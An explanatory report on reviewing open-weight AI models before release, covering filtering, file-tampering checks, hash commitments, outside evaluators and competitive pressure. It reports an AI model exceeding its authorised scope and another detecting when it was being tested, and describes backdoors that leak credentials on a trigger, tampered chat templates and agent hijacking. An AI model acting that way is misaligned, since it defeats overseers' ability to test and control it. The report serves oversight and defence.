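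Maiwald and colleagues then experimented on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering worked as intended at first. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Training the filtered models on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing time cost between $47 and $79.

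The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued up to a trillion parameters, the size of Large 4, restoring the ability would cost about $26,000. This is a crude extrapolation from a different kind of model, but the true cost would have to be about 40 times this estimate to exceed $1 million, the low end of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

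Partial filtering may do even less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training but made no such reduction for its closed model o4-mini. After OpenAI removed refusals from both, their biology scores were similar. Tse and colleagues point out that a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge can still use it if an attacker supplies it in a prompt.

Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes misuse harder for people who would use a downloaded model without modifying it, and it doesn't damage the model for everyone else. Some researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model, which the developer could remove before publication while giving trusted users the complete version. But filtering doesn't prove that a model is safe, so the developer still has to train a test copy on the filtered-out material and measure how much dangerous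 knowledge it regains.

### Checking the files for tampering

The tests so far measure what a model can do, but they won't reliably reveal whether someone has altered it. An altered model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Unless a tester happens to create those conditions, the model behaves normally and passes.

Researchers planted backdoors in models several times in 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared in a coding tool, the altered model leaked the project's credentials. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted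 a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

Reviewers also need to examine the files packaged with the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that tampered files distributed with open models passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe.

Comparing files works better than questioning the model. The developer can keep a protected copy of the weights from the end of training and check that the files match it before uploading them. If the protected copy is clean, an exact match shows that the upload is clean too, and nobody needs to work out what a change does. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some hidden changes remained visible when the researchers compared a model with a reference copy, though it doesn't claim that comparison exposes every attack.

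An exact match can't rule out earlier tampering, such as a dishonest employee adding poisoned data during training. The developer also needs to control who can alter the data and the training software, and to record their changes. Its review can't cover copies that other people modify and republish. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour. The origin is easier to establish if the developer signs the model's files.

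### Deciding and recording the decision

Tse and colleagues sort the results into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original and modified copies. A yellow-zone model needs restricted or staged access, for example through an API while the developer continues its review. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

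The hardest cases will be results close to a threshold. Tse and colleagues say that risk estimates for open-weight models should come with wider uncertainty than estimates for closed ones, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. A developer that accepts this would treat a result just below a threshold as a reason to delay.

The decision should apply only to the version the reviewers tested. Under the framework, a developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. Mistral would have had two reasons to retest Large 4, because it trained the model further during the hold and then changed the release from an API to a download.

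The record should identify the tested files and state the budget assumed for an attacker, the thresholds, the results, the comparison models and the outside reviewers' objections. Some details, such as the training data for a dangerous version, should stay private. OpenAI published only an outline of its methods and did not release its retrained models, but readers can still follow its reasoning and disagree with it. Other developers have published less. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs.

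### What a careful review can still miss

A short review can miss abilities that better tools later reveal. OpenAI's model card describes the model's hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better software around the model or better ways of drawing out its abilities could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and that they didn't restore the biology material OpenAI had filtered out. A longer hold would let reviewers close some of these gaps, but they still couldn't test with tools that don't exist yet.

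Tests can also demonstrate danger but can't prove its absence. One successful attack on a simulated network shows that a model can do it, while a run of failures leaves room for doubt. OpenAI ran 30 trials on its cyber range tests. Suppose a model really succeeds in 9.5% of attempts. The chance that it fails 30 independent attempts in a row is

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Thirty failures in 30 trials are consistent with a success rate of almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts with the model would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. More trials would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the tasks and tools the reviewers chose.

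A model can't fail a review that has no threshold, however thorough the tests are. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should pause a release, and it plans to publish "stop conditions" later. Mistral announced no threshold for Large 4 either. Both developers could have published their models after almost any test result.

If reviews compare a model only with those already public, the accepted level of risk can rise gradually. Suppose every developer accepts a model that scores up to three points above the best open one on a test of dangerous biology. Ten such releases in a row could raise the best open score by 30 points, with every model passing its review. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A developer would therefore also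 need a fixed score above which it would not publish, even if a competitor had already published a model above that score.

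## How could outsiders check that a hold is real?

Outsiders may have only a developer's word for what happened during a hold, even if the developer announced it, described a careful review and published the weights on time. The statement "we are holding the weights for review" contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who could supply it |
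|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the stated group has the weights | A list of who holds copies, access logs, a security audit | Security auditors, evaluators working inside the company |
| The review took place | A dated report naming the reviewer, the tests and the results | Outside evaluators, government institutes |
| Its result could have changed the decision | A threshold fixed in advance, and a decision made after the results arrived | Evaluators who can read internal records, employees |
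| The published files are the ones reviewed | Matching fingerprints | The developer and reviewer, after which anyone can check |

### Has anyone else got the weights?

A developer can't prove that no copy of the weights has been stolen. A public leak would show that one had, but a careful thief would keep the file private, so the absence of a leak is weak evidence. Outsiders can learn more by asking how hard the weights would have been to steal and how many people had the opportunity.

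In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale for the first question. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, low-effort attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
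| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

RAND expected the fifth level to take years to reach and to need help from national security agencies.

The security level a hold needs depends on how the hold might end. If the developer will almost certainly publish within weeks, a foreign intelligence service gains little by stealing weights it could soon download, and level 3 is probably enough. But if the review might lead the developer to cancel the release, a theft would defeat the purpose of the hold, and the weights need strong protection for as long as they exist. The developer can't know in advance which case applies, so it should protect the weights as if it might cancel the release.

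RAND's advice includes keeping copies on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people reach them and making it hard to move large files out. The last measure suits a short hold. For example, one terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, and a three-week hold lasts about 1.8 × 10⁶ seconds. If the machines holding the weights can send out no more than about 4.4 million bits a second in total, a full copy can't leave over the network before the hold ends. Compressing the file to half its size would halve the time needed, and the limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

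Leaks can also come from people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread through file-sharing networks. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its source.

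Each full copy given to a reviewer adds another place from which the weights could leak. Mistral avoided this risk with Large 4 to the extent that its partners used a private API, but API access makes it harder to check that the tested files match the published ones.

Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models on restricted clusters that follow much of RAND's advice. Mathur reports that the company plans to move more research into similar environments and replace outside software with its own. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the changes. All of this information comes from the company. The 18,000 security issues it says it fixed are evidence of effort, but not of how many remain or which attackers the clusters could stop.

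An outside auditor could answer the second question. Developers can reasonably object that publishing a detailed audit would help attackers plan a theft, so the auditor could publish only the security level it tested against, the date and the number of organisations holding copies.

### Did the review happen, and could it have changed anything?

When a developer publishes nothing about its tests, outsiders can't tell whether it carried out a review. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model v3.2 in December 2025, and the accompanying documentation didn't mention safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run them without publishing the results.

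A dated report from a named reviewer would show whether a review took place. It should state which version the reviewer tested, with what access and for how long, and what the reviewer could not examine. The security firms' statements that Mistral published were closer to endorsements than to this kind of report.

It is harder to establish that a bad result would have changed the decision, because this concerns something that didn't happen. A threshold announced before testing is good evidence, especially if the developer also names the person who will apply it. Dates can also help, because findings delivered after the developer had committed to publishing probably had little influence. Internal messages and minutes would be better evidence still, but only some reviewers can see them.

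### Reports from outside evaluators

An outside report is most useful when the evaluator is free to criticise the developer. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, METR examined part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

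Not every outside evaluator can publish freely. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, with access close to an employee's.

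A developer's power to choose which reports appear can make even an honest report misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders think a model has a 20% chance of a serious problem, and that a reviewer finds such a problem 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean report lowers the chance of a problem to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

Now suppose the developer quietly hires five such reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. If the model has a problem, the chance that at least one reviewer misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who knew of this practice should then put the chance of a problem, after reading the clean report, at

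(0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

The developer can name all its reviewers when the hold begins, so that outsiders would notice if one of them never reported.

Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation for their next project, and some need its money. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Paying evaluators from a shared fund would reduce the financial pressure, but the developer would still control access unless a law required it to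 let them in.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would embed evaluators too. Such evaluators could help check a hold because they could watch the decision as well as test the model. They could read the threshold before the results came in, see when the findings reached the managers and ask what those managers did with them.

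Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, comes fairly close to this kind of outside check. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can publicly explain the nature of any removal and say whether it thought the removal was justified. METR has also produced findings that would be hard to obtain from outside. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast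 as in 2025.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the access fell well short of an employee's, noting that the assessors can't use the company's internal chat system. Checking a hold would require examining whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and he noted that none of the four projects covers this.

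The detailed terms could also matter a good deal in a dispute over a hold:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
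- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a developer applied that term to a held model and then cancelled the release, the public might never learn why.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. A developer has secrets to protect, and giving outsiders free access to its systems is a security risk. But if the developer also chooses who is interviewed, an evaluator may never meet staff who thought the review was a formality. A better compromise would let the evaluator choose whom to interview and the developer ask for specific secrets to be kept out of the report.

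Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his objection. The outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. But a hold involves only one model, a few weeks of testing and one decision, so a team of six could plausibly read most of the important records.

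### Government institutes

Government testers have technical skill and, in some fields, classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a voluntary agreement. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first looked harmless. When it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, it took control in about half of its attempts.

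OpenAI chose to tell that story, which ended well. An institute that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily may hesitate to publish an unfavourable one. Governments may also stay silent because their tests are classified, because their own agencies want to use a model's hacking abilities, or because they are customers of the developer.

An institute could confirm which version it tested, when, and whether the developer had its findings before deciding to publish, all without revealing its methods. These details would have improved the record on Large 4, where Mistral said only that "state authorities" were among the testers.

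### Employees who know otherwise

Employees are often the only people who know whether a review could really have stopped a release. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

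These protections would not apply to many sham holds. If a developer only pretended to wait, an employee might have no violation to report, because no law required the wait. If the model was not especially dangerous, there would be no catastrophic risk to report either. Engineers outside the safety team may not qualify for SB 53's protection, and going to a journalist is riskier than going to a regulator.

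Employees may also be unsure what they can tell an invited evaluator. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to make others more cautious. A developer could reassure staff by telling them in writing, at the start of a hold, what they may discuss with the reviewers.

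### Liability for false statements

SB 53 prohibits developers above its computing threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following the safety framework the law requires them to publish. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming to have tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Mistral probably could not have faced a penalty for statements about Large 4, because training the model appears to have used too little computation to reach the threshold.

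The document that contains the promise can also matter. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, alongside its more detailed voluntary policy. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this means one submission for the law and another "for real". If a company promised a hold only in a voluntary policy or a blog post, breaking that promise would not breach the rule about following its legal framework, though the broader rule about misleading statements on catastrophic risk might still apply.

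General consumer law covers more developers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, including misleading claims likely to affect a customer's decisions. A bank that bought API access because it believed outside experts were vetting the model might be such a customer. California's Unfair Competition Law has a similar prohibition, and the state is now using it against an AI company.

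On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI had given assurances that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices, KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

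No court has tested the allegations, but the case could help establish when a company's description of its own safety work counts as deception. Such cases move slowly, however. Bonta opened his investigation in September, two months after the attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A three-week hold would end before a similar investigation had properly begun, and no judgment could recall the weights once they were released.

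Liability can also make announcements less informative. A developer takes a legal risk if it promises that "two outside teams will test the final weights, and we will not publish if either finds X", but almost none if it says that partners "will be testing the model", because one test by one partner would make that statement true. Penalties for false statements therefore work best alongside a rule or contract that specifies what the developer must disclose.

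### Matching the files with a hash commitment

Outsiders can check that the published files are the ones a reviewer identified by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a trillion gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file.

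A hash commitment for a hold would have four steps:

1. When the hold starts, the developer computes the fingerprint of every file it plans to release and puts them in a list, L. It picks a long random number, r, and publishes C = SHA-256(r ‖ L), where ‖ means that one follows the other.
2. It gives the reviewer r and access to the files. The reviewer computes C independently and checks that it matches the published value.
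3. The reviewer tests the model and names C in its report.
4. When the developer releases the files, it also publishes r. Anyone can then recompute C and compare.

A computer that processes a gigabyte a second would need about 17 minutes to fingerprint a one-terabyte model.

The developer can't cheat by preparing two sets of files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, about the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin-mining machines in 2025, that would take some 11 billion years.

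The random number keeps the commitment secret until release. Without it, a thief selling stolen weights could use the published fingerprint to prove to buyers that they were genuine. The random number matters even more if the developer commits to a short document, such as a threshold it doesn't want to reveal yet. If the document contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched. With a random number included, the developer can keep the threshold private during testing and later prove that the threshold didn't change.

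A match proves that the released files are identical to the ones the developer committed to. It also proves that the files existed by the date C was published, provided the developer published it somewhere the developer can't edit afterwards, such as an independent public log. It doesn't prove that anyone tested the files, that the tests were good or that nobody else has a copy. The fingerprints will still match if someone planted a backdoor before step 1.

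Step 2 is the hardest in practice. A reviewer who uses the model only through an API can't compute its fingerprint and has to trust the developer about which version is running. The reviewer could take a copy, which increases the risk of a leak, or work on the developer's machines and watch the files load. Some recent processors can issue a signed statement of what they have loaded, which would let a reviewer who trusts the chip maker and the developer's setup check remotely.

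Worst-case testing requires a version of the model without refusals. Removing refusals changes the weights, so that version will never match the release, even if everyone is honest. The reviewer should start from the committed files, make or supervise the changes, and give both fingerprints in its report. The same applies to watermarked copies and to compressed versions, such as the one for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that news.at says was released with Large 4. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but it isn't proof of fraud.

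### When training continues during the hold

Further training also changes the fingerprint. If Mistral had committed to a fingerprint of the preview's weights on 6 October, the files it published on 29 October would not have matched, because the released model had three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Readers could have correctly inferred from the mismatch that a report on the preview might not apply to the release.

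Each version therefore needs its own fingerprint and fresh tests. The reviewer can test early versions to find problems while there is time to fix them, but the developer should then stop training, commit to the final files and give the reviewer enough time to test them. For Large 4, this would have required at least two commitments, one for the preview and one for the release, with a third if the partners' version had different weights.

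A developer allowed to make several commitments could cheat by committing to twenty versions, having them all tested and revealing only the one that passed. The developer should therefore number its commitments publicly, and the reviewer should state how many versions it tested and what it found in each. A final version that passes after nineteen failures may be a real improvement, or it may have passed by luck.

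### Signing and provenance

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show who vouches for it. A developer can show this by signing the file with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have. The signature depends on both the key and the file's fingerprint, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a way to establish trust between the producers and users of models.

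In their October 2026 paper on open-weight models, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking signatures. They write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," as quoted by Help Net Security. They advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

It makes sense for a company to check the developer's signature before testing a model, because it may otherwise spend weeks on a model that someone altered after publication. But the signature shows only that the holder of the developer's key approved the files. A thief with the key could sign a tampered version, and an honest developer can sign a model that nobody has reviewed. For a hold, the reviewer should also sign the files' fingerprint with its own key and attach its report. Anyone who downloads the model could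 then check both signatures in a few minutes. If another company retrains the model and republishes it, neither signature will match the new files, and that company will have to sign its own version and find its own reviewer.

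## Does voluntary restraint last when competitors keep releasing?

A developer that holds back its weights can lose users to any competitor that publishes first, even if outsiders can confirm every detail of the hold. Several developers have still chosen to wait while others kept releasing. Most of them had ways to limit their losses, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that let them relax their safeguards or keep going if competitors do not hold back.

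### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose developers A and B have finished similar open-weight models, and each must decide whether to publish now or complete a three-week review. If only one publishes, it takes users worth g from the other. If anyone publishes an unreviewed model, each developer also expects to suffer harm h, from a backlash against the whole industry or its own conscience. Because the models are similar, h is about the same whether one or both are public. h is usually much smaller than the total harm, most of which falls on other people.

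With the invented values g = 3 and h = 2, the results compared with both waiting are:

| | B waits | B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A publishes now** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Developers A and B would each rather both wait than both publish. But whatever B does, A does better by publishing. If B waits, A gets +1 instead of 0, and if B publishes, A gets −2 instead of −5. The same is true of B, so both publish. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that waits alone gets the worst result, because it loses users and the public faces the risk anyway.

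Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing, partly because Dario Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

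### What makes waiting worthwhile

Waiting can also bring benefits, such as a better reputation or less legal risk. If r is the value of those benefits to a developer, its best choice depends on how r compares with the users it would lose:

| Users lost by waiting alone (g) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than r | Wait, whatever the other developer does |
| Between r and r + h | Wait only if the other developer will probably wait too |
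| More than r + h | Publish, whatever the other developer does |

In the invented example, r is zero, so g is more than r + h and both developers publish. Cutting the hold from three weeks to one would reduce g to about 1, and each developer would then wait if it expected the other to. Selling API access during the hold also reduces g, since fewer customers switch to a competitor. Mistral kept its hold short and sold API access throughout, which helps explain why it was able to wait even though Chinese developers had already published models that scored higher.

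Amodei thinks reputation is a strong force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, other companies became much more interested in those practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which could mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

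Fear of regulation can also lead a developer to wait, either because it expects lawmakers to punish careless releases or because it hopes that visible caution will persuade them not to pass a law. The second motive weakens once a law looks certain or impossible.

An agreement to wait together helps most when g is between r and r + h. Neither developer then gains by breaking the agreement, so each needs only some assurance that the other will keep it. If g is greater than r + h, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so it needs penalties. Agreements are also harder to maintain in larger groups. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all ten wait is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An agreement among competitors to delay their products may also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition.

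A competitor's release also reduces the harm a hold can prevent. OpenAI finished reviewing gpt-oss even though rival open models came out in the meantime. But it made its money from closed models, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company that depends on open ones.

### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

The most systematic evidence on voluntary AI promises covers the commitments companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models in tests. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done so.

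The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points, about eight of a possible 48.

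A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had never promised to publish these details, and some may have kept them private for security reasons.

The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because companies might have taken many of the same steps without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Six months is too long for a hold that lasts a few weeks, but a developer could answer the same questions on the day it publishes the weights.

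### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic dropped that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe.

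This is the problem in the first table, and the new policy is more defensible than it may sound. A developer with a large lead loses fewer users by waiting than a mid-ranked developer does, and its wait prevents more harm because nobody else has an equivalent model. However, the policy offers little protection when no company has a clear lead and several may have dangerous models.

OpenAI has a similar exception. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every developer had such a clause and used it freely, they would all lower their requirements to match the least careful developer's.

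Anthropic had already revised an earlier promise. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time any of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

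Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should revise such commitments often. He compares them to the first version of a product, released early and improved as the company learns. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep revising their frameworks and resolve the open questions.

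That is a good way to judge testing methods, which improve with experience. It works less well for a promise to pause, because such a promise is meant to bind the company when keeping it hurts its business. A hold has the advantage of covering one model for a few weeks, so people can easily remember what the developer promised.

### Costly restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in 2026 while their competitors kept releasing. These cases all involve closed models, so they are evidence about restraint in general and only indirectly about holds on weights.

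OpenAI had a mixed record with GPT-6 Astra. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But it released Astra even though, according to 80,000 Hours, the testers found that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

OpenAI was more cautious with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

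While OpenAI held its model back, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The hold cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the hold, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

The hold that set Anthropic back most began in February, when it first had its Mythos-class models. Until June, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold also couldn't stop other developers from releasing similar models. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from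 Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he calls the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead over China. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

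Mathur reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News quotes Amodei saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", but notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. The newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

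These decisions show that some companies will give up part of a lead without a law or an agreement, but smaller developers of open models might not do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their existing models while they waited. A company that gives its weights away earns less from its old models, and its users can switch easily because many hosting companies offer competing models. But a hold on finished weights is usually shorter than these delays, and the developer can sell API access in the meantime.

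### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have tried voluntary restraint for longer. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust. Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution, but the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

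In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the toxic emissions that American facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They adjusted for differences such as facility size. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

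King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company could join the programme, benefit from its reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others. The study was not an experiment, so some of the difference between members and non-members may reflect the kinds of companies that joined.

The comparison applies best to broad pledges that many AI companies sign together, such as the White House commitments. A company can sign one to improve its reputation, do little else, and take only a small share of the blame if the pledge fails. This is harder to do with a hold, because one named developer makes a specific promise about one model and anyone can see whether it has released the weights.

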